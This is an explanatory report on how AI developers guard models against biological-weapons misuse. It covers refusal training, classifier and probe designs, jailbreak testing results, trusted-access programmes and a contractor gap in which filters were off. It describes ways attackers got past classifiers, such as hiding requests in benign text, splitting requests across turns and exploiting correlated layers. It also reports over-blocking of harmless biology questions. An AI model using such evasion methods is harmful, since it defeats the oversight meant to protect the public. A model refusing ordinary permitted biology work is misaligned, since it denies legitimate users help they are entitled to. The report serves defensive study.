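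It is less clear that the reasoning itself improves the decision. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open-weight reasoning models. They could use a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether it would refuse, with up to about 88% accuracy. The written reasoning sometimes appeared to reverse an earlier decision, but 71% to 92% of these apparent reversals had no measurable effect on the outcome.

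They also tested six training methods meant to improve safety reasoning. Most of the methods traded one kind of error for the other, as these examples show:

| Method and model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe on Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 30.9% | 6.0% → 44.6% |
| RAPO on Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 17.7% | 21.2% → 49.9% |
| STAR-1 on gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% |

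Ri and colleagues chose hard prompts, which raises the rates of harmful answers, and their models were much smaller than the best closed ones, so the results do not refute OpenAI's findings for o1 or GPT-5. But they show that a model can write careful-looking paragraphs about safety without getting better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

### Why the attacker has to know the defence

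A real attacker who is refused will try something else, and may have read the paper describing the defence. Replaying old jailbreaks doesn't test a model against an attacker who adapts, and the developer may have already trained the model on those jailbreaks.

A reasoning model trained with *SAVeR²* (2026) blocked 97.33% of attacks on average, but the attacks named in the test, including suffixes and PAIR, date from 2023. In the same test, STAR-1 blocked 86.67%. On Ri and colleagues' harder prompts, a Qwen model trained with STAR-1 answered 41.0% of harmful requests and refused 45.5% of harmless ones. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the first study alone gives a much more favorable picture of STAR-1.

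In 2025, Nasr and colleagues fully or substantially broke 12 published defences, including circuit breakers. They followed the usual rule in computer security of assuming that the attacker knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power. By their standard, a defence that can be broken after a day of work on a cluster of ordinary chips is not secure.

That is the right standard for a claim that nobody can break a defence. A developer trying to stop a beginner from making a pathogen can also benefit from a weaker defence, if breaking it takes skills the beginner lacks or so many attempts that the developer would notice. The developer therefore needs to know how much work an informed attacker must do, as well as whether the attack eventually succeeds.

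### Long conversations and divided requests

Most of these tests use one request and one reply. Zou and colleagues limited their claims for circuit breakers to single-turn conversations, and Ri and colleagues did not test longer ones either. But Cisco's testers jailbroke major chatbots in conversations of up to five turns.

Refusal training is poorly suited to long conversations because answers that are safe individually may be harmful in combination. Each question could be one that a student might ask. If the model refuses the first question that might lead to dangerous information, it turns away many students and scientists, but if it waits until the user's purpose is obvious, it may already have given most of the help.

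Judging the answer instead of the intent only partly protects against a harmful request split into several questions. A safe-completion model can withhold dangerous details however innocent a question looks, but several answers that each follow the policy could together provide something it would forbid. Developers can train on whole conversations, and GPT-Red's practice attacks include some that develop over several turns. But a model without access to a user's other conversations cannot connect questions asked across them, so the developer's monitoring has to connect them.

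### What refusals add to other safeguards

Xander Davies leads work on jailbreaks at the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers have broken every model they have tried. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he says that jailbreaking has nevertheless become much harder. The team needed about 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. On a single model, jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to find, while those for other kinds of harm took about 10 minutes.

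Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted investment, such as classifiers and extra training, and much less to models becoming more intelligent. His times don't separate the effects of these causes, so we can't tell how much of the five hours came from better refusals. The times are also for experts, and a beginner would probably need longer.

Refusals are still worth having alongside classifiers. They stop people who simply ask, and they force an attacker to find an input that gets past both the model and the classifier. They also keep working when the classifier is off, as SecureBio's test of the updated GPT-6.2 Astra showed.

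For biology, though, developers want more protection than refusals can give. The same training has to make a model refuse dangerous requests and keep it useful to biologists, and improving one often worsens the other. Fixing a weakness in refusals also means changing the model, which could alter its behaviour elsewhere. A separate classifier is trained for only one task, and developers can retrain it without changing the model.

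## Screening questions and answers with classifiers

Researchers at Anthropic first tried to make their model safer by training it on attacks that had worked. The model's resistance to attacks did not carry over reliably to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. Sharma and colleagues therefore left the model as it was and added classifiers to screen the questions it receives and the answers it gives. They called these Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with.

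### From written rules to a trained classifier

The method has six steps:

1. Write the rules. The published example, for chemical weapons, forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of school chemistry and common medicines.
2. Generate examples. A helpful-only model writes questions on every topic in the rules, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would make the training data worse.
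3. Vary the examples. Software translates them, rewords them and applies known jailbreaks, alone and in combination, while keeping the meaning the same. A model also invents new attacks, including some that develop over a long conversation.
4. Add ordinary harmless text, which Anthropic collected from contractors instead of taking it from its users.
5. Train the classifiers, which are themselves language models, to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.
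6. Choose the score above which the system blocks. A lower limit catches more attacks but produces more false positives.

The list of allowed topics is as important as the list of forbidden ones. When the researchers left out the allowed topics, the classifiers caught fewer attacks, probably because a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons work has to be set more leniently to keep false positives down.

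Written rules also make the system easy to change, because a developer can edit them, generate new examples and train a new classifier. Anthropic redrew the boundary for Fable 5 this way in 2026. But the examples can only cover dangers and disguises that the rule-writers thought of or the generating model produced. Larger classifiers, more examples and more kinds of variation all improved detection.

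### Why the answer needs its own check

An input classifier checks a question before the model answers it. This stops openly dangerous questions, but an attacker can disguise a question in many ways. An output classifier checks the model's answer, where dangerous content often appears openly even when the question was disguised, because the attacker must be able to understand and use the answer.

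Checking only finished answers would make users wait, so the output classifier gives a new score after every token. Let y be 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let pₜ be the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the chance that the full answer is harmful. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ × (error in predicting the next tokens) + Σ [−y log pₜ − (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ)],

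where Σ adds up every position in the answer. The second part is small when the estimates match the label. The first part, with a weight of λ, helps the classifier keep its general grasp of language. As training goes on, the researchers gradually replace pₜ with the highest score so far. This matches how the system works in use, where a single score above the limit stops the answer for good.

A user might still see something dangerous before the output classifier stops an answer. To measure how often this happens, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 outputs from attacks, of which the system blocked 96.7%, and cut the answers where the classifier would have stopped them. The text already shown was harmful in 1.17% of all the attempts.

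An attacker can also evade the output classifier by asking the model to disguise its answer. The researchers therefore trained the input classifier to block requests for answers that nobody could understand without seeing the question.

### What Sharma and colleagues' tests showed

For the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 took an active part. They had to find one strategy that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours on this. The plausible range was 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so Sharma and colleagues report "over 3,000" hours.

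A reply counted as a success if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a helpful-only model's reply. None of the testers' 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best tester reached six by combining several reports.

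Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. FAR.AI later defined one as a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of requests, and any of the nine reports that reached eight questions would have met that threshold at the half-detail standard. However, Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers had mainly exploited the grading. Their answers scored points by being long or by responding to a milder question than the original, so they were probably less useful than their scores suggest.

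More seriously, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate too high for a commercial chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed topics and rules about chemical weapons. In automated tests on jailbreaks that used disguises missing from its training data, this version blocked more than 95% of them, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, although the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

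These good results come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, but the practical version faced only automated attacks. The study therefore did not show that one system could withstand skilled people without disrupting ordinary use.

It does give a rough idea of how much each layer contributed. The researchers replayed a random tenth of the human testers' requests against four versions of the system:

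| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the helpful-only model rarely gave a successful answer, probably because testers had changed the questions so much that a full reply no longer answered the original. Refusal training prevented few of these successes, and the classifiers prevented most of them.

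Sharma and colleagues also estimated what incomplete answers would mean for a long project. They assumed that a fully detailed answer gives someone a 95% chance of completing a step, and a half-detailed answer a 50% chance. Based on their best tester, they assumed that an attacker would get full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. The average chance of completing a step is then

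0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

An attacker's chance of finishing ten steps falls from about 60% with an unrestricted model to about 7%. In the researchers' simulation, the chance of finishing 50 steps falls about 100,000-fold. But the researchers assume that the attacker needs the model for every step and never recovers from a mistake. Real attackers could try again or look elsewhere, so the true benefit is probably much smaller.

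### What the release version blocked

In May 2025, Anthropic tested the biology classifiers it was about to release with Claude Opus 4. It counted an attempt as blocked if the system stopped either the question or the answer.

| Test | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| Material from an internal uplift trial about planning an attack | 100% |
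| 10,000 variations on 25 dangerous biology questions, using known jailbreaks | 99.7% |
| Effective attacks from earlier testing by outsiders | 98.3% |

Anthropic did not aim to block every question in the first two tests, because both leave out the most hazardous material and include many questions a virologist might need to ask. A classifier that blocked them all would be too strict. The classifiers blocked nearly two thirds of WMDP, which shows that they already covered a lot of material that is close to dangerous but not dangerous itself.

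The uplift trial is a better test of coverage because its questions were about the kind of attack Anthropic wants to prevent. But if its participants used a model without safeguards, as in the company's published planning trial, they had no reason to disguise their questions. The 99.7% figure measures resistance only to known disguises, and Anthropic also trains its classifiers on variations of known jailbreaks.

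The last row can be compared with the prototype that people had attacked for thousands of hours, which blocked 93.1% of the same attacks. The release version blocked more of them, even though Anthropic wanted it to produce far fewer false positives. However, the company warned that its production classifiers were smaller than those in the human test and might be less robust. Also, nobody had designed these attacks to beat the new version.

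Classifiers also have to work wherever customers can reach the model. Anthropic regularly sends the same test prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google cloud platforms to check that all three block the same content. Such a check might not cover every use of a model, and Anthropic's biology filters were off for its contractors for eleven months.

### Judging the question and answer together

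*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two general weaknesses that further testing exposed in the 2025 design. Some attacks hid a harmful request inside a larger harmless text. Others produced answers that seemed harmless without the question, which the output classifier did not receive.

Both attacks made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. These relative losses in accuracy, known as the jailbreak tax, were 56% and 34%. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured, because the difference between the two losses suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

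A single exchange classifier replaced the two classifiers. It checks each part of the answer together with the question, because an odd answer that seems meaningless by itself may be plainly dangerous when read with the question. The new classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair because a larger model now checked the answers.

To reduce computation, the researchers put a small classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier checks all traffic and passes on whatever looks suspicious, about 10%. A false alarm at this stage uses a little extra computation but does not block the user, so the small classifier can be oversensitive. Together with other savings, this cut computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

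### Reading the model's internal states

The cheapest check uses the representations, also called activations, that the main model has already computed while writing. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each number in them by a weight and adds up the results. If hₜ is the list of activations at token t, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

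pₜ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−zₜ)), where zₜ = w · hₜ + b.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

The researchers changed the usual training in two ways. First, they averaged zₜ over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not make the probe flag an exchange. Second, they weighted each position in proportion to exp(zₜ), using the averaged score. Harmful answers often begin harmlessly, but the training label covers the whole exchange, so ordinary training would teach the probe to give high scores to harmless openings. With the weighting, positions that look harmless count for little, so the probe can score these openings low with little penalty.

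On about 7,000 stored exchanges from human testing, the best probe missed slightly more attacks than a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small but complete language model. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions, which is a serious drawback in biology.

In the final system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The researchers tried it on real traffic in December 2025, and testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it.

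The table compares this design with the earlier ones. A jailbreak is counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 requests | 0.073% |
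| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in computation, which makes it practical for a developer to run the safeguard on every conversation. The drop in refusals is smaller than the earlier study's figure of 0.38% suggests, because the older design's refusal rate was only 0.073% in this comparison.

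The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 requests to the final system, compared with about four expected at the older design's rate. Luck could explain part of that difference. No tester found a strategy that got the system to answer all eight questions in even half the usual detail. However, experts outside the test programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without a probe. The final system may have done better partly because fewer such experts tested it.

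### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind protect their models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar two-stage system. Fast classifiers check every conversation for content related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If any of them flags it, a second model, which takes more compute but can reason about the policy, identifies which kind of threat, if any, the answer belongs to and blocks the answer if the risk is high.

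OpenAI's first check screens for biology as a subject, while Anthropic's screens for harm. The subject is easier to recognise than harm, and flagging a biologist's ordinary question does not itself block the answer, because OpenAI's second model can still allow it. However, the second model has to examine many harmless conversations about biology.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's activations. If they predict harmful content, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue, so a false alarm causes only a short delay. Activations differ between models, so OpenAI must retrain the classifiers for each one.

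Besides blocking help with weapons, OpenAI restricts some dual-use help, such as troubleshooting certain virus experiments, for users outside its trusted access programme. It does this because, like Anthropic, it expects a beginner to need sustained help, and it is less worried about a single answer that gets past one layer of defence.

SecureBio tested the safeguards with BioTIER, a set of biology prompts that runs from harmless to high-risk. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that that model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the prompts that SecureBio wanted blocked, but it answered only 95.3% of the harmless ones, so its false positive rate was nearly five times as high.

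SecureBio notes that the best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts by combining refusal training with safeguards around the model. Astra still fell short of that, leaving 17% of the prompts unrefused. Its answers to those prompts may not all be dangerous, because SecureBio has found that the answers models give vary a lot in risk.

In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ties its safeguards to capability thresholds called critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies safeguards before a model reaches one. The website ConductAtlas reports that, according to the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, mitigations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks remain active.

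These statements show when Google DeepMind uses safeguards, but not how its classifiers work or how many dangerous answers they stop. OpenAI's card gives outsiders much more to examine. That makes OpenAI's safeguards easier to criticise but does not prove they are stronger.

### Why two layers can miss the same attack

All these designs rely on several layers, and the benefit depends on whether the layers fail on different attacks. The chance that an attack gets past two layers is

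P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose that each of two layers misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the second layer also misses 10% of the attacks that get past the first, so together they miss 1%. If the second layer misses half of the attacks that get past the first, together they miss 5%. If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, together they miss 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. Testing each layer alone would show the same 10% miss rate in all three cases.

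In Sharma and colleagues' test, adding the output classifier cut the attack success rate from 2% to 0.5%, so it missed about a quarter of the attacks that got past the other layers. This improvement is useful, but multiplying failure rates from separate tests could make a system look much safer than it is.

One attack might beat two layers of defense for several reasons. The same disguise can fool both the model and the classifier, especially if a developer built both from similar language models. Two classifiers trained on the same generated examples may both miss attacks that those examples don't cover. Attackers also keep the methods that work, so the attacks a system faces will tend to exploit weaknesses its layers share.

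A bug in the surrounding software can also defeat a layer of defense. In the 2025 test, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a response, which made it seem that one person had found a universal jailbreak.

Developers try to make the layers fail differently. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, probably because the probe uses the main model's activations while the classifier has only the text.

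This helps less against divided requests, because every layer may be right about each exchange and still miss the purpose behind them.

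## Limiting false alarms and giving vetted biologists access

Besides false positives, a classifier produces false negatives, which are dangerous requests it fails to flag. Adjusting the blocking threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

### What each error costs

Anthropic's explanation of its Fable 5 classifier divides biology requests into four groups. The classifier blocks clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests, and a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless but close to dual-use work. It allows only clearly harmless requests.

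Most false positives do little harm, such as making a student look the answer up elsewhere or losing a researcher an hour. The harm adds up over millions of users, though, and some scientists will switch to an open-weight model that has no working safeguards. Most false negatives probably do no harm, because someone who wants to make a biological weapon would usually fail even with a good answer, but a very small number could contribute to a catastrophe.

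A developer can compare the two costs with a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a conversation is malicious, M the average cost of missing a malicious one and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F ÷ (F + M).

If missing a malicious request does a thousand times as much harm as blocking an innocent one, the developer should block any request with more than about a one in a thousand chance of being malicious. If it does a million times as much harm, the threshold falls to about one in a million. Nobody knows the ratio precisely, but the rule explains why a developer might reasonably block a request that it believes is almost certainly innocent.

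### Why most alarms are false

Consider a hypothetical model whose users have 10 million conversations about biology, of which 10 are malicious. A classifier catches 99% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. On average, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious (10) | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Harmless (9,999,990) | about 50,000 | about 9,950,000 |

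The chance that a flagged conversation is malicious is therefore

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 50,000), or about 1 in 5,000.

Harmless conversations outnumber malicious ones by a million to one, so even with its low error rate, the classifier produces far more false alarms than real cases. Catching every malicious conversation would add only 0.1 of a case on average, while halving the false positive rate would remove 25,000 alarms.

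By the rule above, blocking all the flagged conversations makes sense if a miss is more than about 5,000 times as harmful as a false positive. If a miss is a million times as harmful, even a random biology conversation is about risky enough to block, so the developer could justify blocking the whole subject.

The 0.5% is also an average. False positives fall mainly on people whose work resembles weapons research, so a classifier with a low overall rate can still be nearly useless to a particular profession. Suppose virologists and scientists in neighbouring fields have 100,000 of the 10 million conversations but trigger half of the false alarms. The classifier would then interrupt a quarter of their conversations, compared with about one in 400 of everyone else's.

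Fallback makes each false positive less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer from a weaker model. A developer can therefore flag more requests without annoying users more overall. But an attacker who triggers the classifier also gets the weaker model's answer, so the protection depends on what that model can do.

Human review is much harder to justify at this scale. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each flagged conversation, 50,000 of them would take about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, to find ten cases. After thousands of innocent conversations in a row, reviewers would probably also start to miss malicious ones. A second automated check that kept 95% of the real cases and cleared 98% of the false alarms would leave about 1,000 conversations, roughly one in 107 of them malicious, which reviewers could read in about 84 hours.

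### Fable 5's biology restrictions

Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons in its earlier models. By the time it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it was no longer sure this was enough, because the new model was better at real scientific tasks and it worried that well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research. It therefore set the classifiers to redirect almost all biology questions to an older model, at first Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5.

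Anthropic knew that this would frustrate legitimate users. It went ahead because waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology.

According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, AI researchers quickly objected when they learned that Fable 5 would reroute questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes the blocking of basic questions as a running joke. Some users found that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that sessions stopped mid-task, which can be worse than a refusal at the start because the user may have to redo the work. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable sessions, but that figure includes programmers and others who had no reason to mention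 biology.

Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier.

In August it announced that the change had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. People could now use Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Some users still found it too cautious, and one observer joked that it "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

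Anthropic has described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it reported the figure as the reduction in all biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description covers a narrower set of requests, so a virologist could see almost no improvement even if it is accurate.

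The August announcement also gives no figure for how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic said it had verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but the number of missed attacks could still have risen sharply. If the share of attacks caught fell from 99.9% to 99%, ten times as many would get through, and the 85% figure would stay the same.

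The retrained classifier may well be better at both tasks, since Anthropic says it distinguishes harmless from dual-use questions more precisely. But outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from precision and how much from leniency. Anthropic may have withheld the miss rate to avoid helping attackers, though in 2025 it published a similar figure, the share of dangerous test questions that Opus 4's classifiers blocked.

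Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, so Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Later in August, in *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions but told biologists and chemists that they would still have to use the Opus models.

The capability gap between restricted models and fallback models can also shrink quickly. On a protein design test reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users, scored 79.1%. Passing an attacker's request to a model as capable as Opus 5.5 would do little to limit them on a task like this unless that model had strong safeguards of its own.

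### How trusted access works

Trusted access uses information from outside the conversation, because a developer cannot tell from the wording of a dual-use question who is asking it or why. The developer checks a user's identity and work, then loosens the safeguards for that user. In the rule above, a successful check lowers p, the chance that a conversation is malicious. F is higher for working biologists because a block harms them more.

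Anthropic gives vetted biologists access through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Participants use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development, while the safeguards for other subjects stay in place. The first participants had enrolled by late August 2026. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was working with the government to admit more in the US and abroad. By the release of Mythos 5.2, life scientists could apply for access through the programme.

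OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its ordinary models. For the most advanced biology work, OpenAI has a separate arrangement for GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences research model it introduced in April 2026. At that point, only business customers in the United States could apply, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. They had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) adds that OpenAI reserved access for organisations working to improve human health. In September, OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

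The application form for OpenAI's ordinary models shows in some detail what such a check involves. The applicant has to provide:

- a verifiable identity, a link to the organisation and the authority to apply for it
- a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission
- any further documents OpenAI asks for, before approval or afterwards.

Approved uses include vaccine and drug development, public health, genomics, laboratory support and supervised teaching, but a customer may do only the work described in its own application. Because an employee of a respectable organisation might misuse the model, OpenAI also asks the customer to confirm on the form that it has channels for reporting misconduct, reviews who has access, runs background checks where appropriate, and has named a person to watch for insider threats. The customer must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours, and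 OpenAI can suspend access at any time without a refund.

Much of this depends on the customer's honesty and competence. OpenAI can verify that a university exists and that someone works there, but it has a much harder time verifying that the university reviews its access lists or would notice a postdoc asking about something unrelated to the approved project.

Credentials are also weak evidence of good intentions. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic published in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. These scientists might pass an identity check more easily than an amateur would. So might the well-funded teams in Anthropic's threat model for novel weapons, since some of their members would have doctorates and real institutional addresses. Trusted access should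 therefore work best against beginners, and developers have to keep monitoring what approved users do.

Anthropic keeps data from the Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor their use. It is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps prompts and answers in cloud storage the customer controls. Automated monitoring runs there, and the customer's staff do any human review by default.

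### Delay, privacy and unequal access

The developers accept that these arrangements have held up useful research. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The first announced enrolments in Anthropic's biology programme came more than two months after the launch of Fable 5, and professional biologists had to use Opus in the meantime. Export controls contributed to the disruption around Mythos 5, and DIGIT reported that a group of US organisations regained access after the government gave its approval on 26 June.

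The delay matters more if the restricted model is much better at the work. Anthropic reports that nearly 50% of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to a chosen target did so in laboratory tests, compared with the 10% to 15% typical of the field. Such proteins are a starting point for many drugs. A company without access might have to test several times as many designs to get the same number of working ones, although Opus would presumably narrow the gap.

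Privacy is a particular problem for drug companies and for scientists with unpublished results, because their questions can reveal what they are working on. Anthropic lists data retention among the customer complaints it tried to address with Fable 5.1. It developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, and says the system gives them the same privacy as keeping no data while still letting it detect misuse. This is a sensible compromise for an honest company worried about leaks, but it is less reassuring if the customer itself is the threat, because its own staff would be reviewing the alarms. Safety would then depend heavily on the automated monitoring and on whether Anthropic could act without the customer's cooperation.

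Until the new system is ready, Anthropic lets some cybersecurity customers with existing zero-data-retention agreements keep them for Mythos 5.2. The company mentions no such exception for life scientists.

Access has also been unequal. Both companies began with organisations in the United States. A large drug company probably has a security department and lawyers who can approve OpenAI's terms, which include covering certain legal costs if someone breaks the rules. A small laboratory may have neither, and an independent researcher has no institution to vouch for them. Scientists in poorer countries could face a further disadvantage, because developers may find their institutions harder to verify.

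The developers' own scientists have better access than customers do. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports results the company obtained with a combination of Mythos and Opus, while customers still could not use its most capable model for life science research. Testing a model internally before letting others use it is reasonable, and the results help the public judge what the model can do. But they also gave Anthropic a head start in a field where its customers compete.

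There is a good argument for some inequality in access. If a powerful model is going to spread eventually, people who work on detecting and responding to biological threats should have it first. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes trusted access for developers and government partners who do this work. The same argument supports early access for a vaccine laboratory in Nairobi as much as for one in Boston.

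### The contractor gap

Trusted access programmes deliberately loosen safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic also loosened its safeguards by mistake, for far more people. It hires outside workers to converse with its models and rate the answers to produce training data. Its blocking biology classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms these workers used from May 2025, when it first released models with such classifiers, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

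Anthropic had left the vetting of these workers to outside vendors. It later acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in its threat model, and that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them. The vast majority of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

The Next Web traces the failure to a software setting meant only for internal use. The setting turned off both blocking and logging, so the system did not record flagged conversations or send them for review. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts but would have had to search them to notice a problem. A research team that needs an exemption from blocking hardly ever needs one from logging, and keeping the two settings separate would have given Anthropic a chance to spot the mistake within days.

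After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The results were:

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming by others | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62 of the remaining transcripts and a random 30 from the red-teaming exercises. They found a few potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

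That conclusion is plausible, but the review doesn't firmly establish it. Sonnet 5 may have missed some harmful conversations, especially if someone split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions. In the red-teaming transcripts, someone who had taken the job in order to misuse the model could pass off dangerous questions as part of the work. If staff checked 30 of the 378 and found no misuse, a standard calculation still allows for misuse in up to about 9% of the 378. The shortness of the conversations is reassuring mainly if an attacker needs sustained help. Anthropic usually assumes this about beginners, but it is a less safe assumption about experts.

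Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a possible source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, which it published while the gap was still open. In August it raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biology classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not obtain the model's parameters or any customer data, but Anthropic's monitoring had not detected them in the several weeks the route was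 open.

Anthropic disclosed both failures voluntarily, partly to get other developers to look for similar gaps. Mowshowitz felt slightly more positive about the company after reading the August report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to admit to all of them. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether rivals' exemptions are better controlled.

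## Testing whether the safeguards hold

Anthropic's contractor gap lasted eleven months because nobody noticed that a safeguard was off. A safeguard that is running can also fail if someone finds a way past it. Developers look for such weaknesses through red-teaming, the authorised attempt to break a system.

A failed attack does not prove that a model is safe, because the testers may have lacked skill or time, or asked the wrong questions. A good test makes these explanations less likely.

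### Choosing the threat and the questions

The threat determines what counts as a failure. In 2025, Anthropic was mainly worried about beginners who need sustained help, so its testers looked for universal jailbreaks. A developer worried about a trained biologist stuck on one problem would have to treat a single detailed answer as a failure, even if testers found no universal jailbreak.

Some requests seem dangerous only because they state a criminal purpose, which an attacker can leave out. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) therefore wanted requests whose content was harmful whatever reason the user gave. They describe this work in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's comparison of models. The requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

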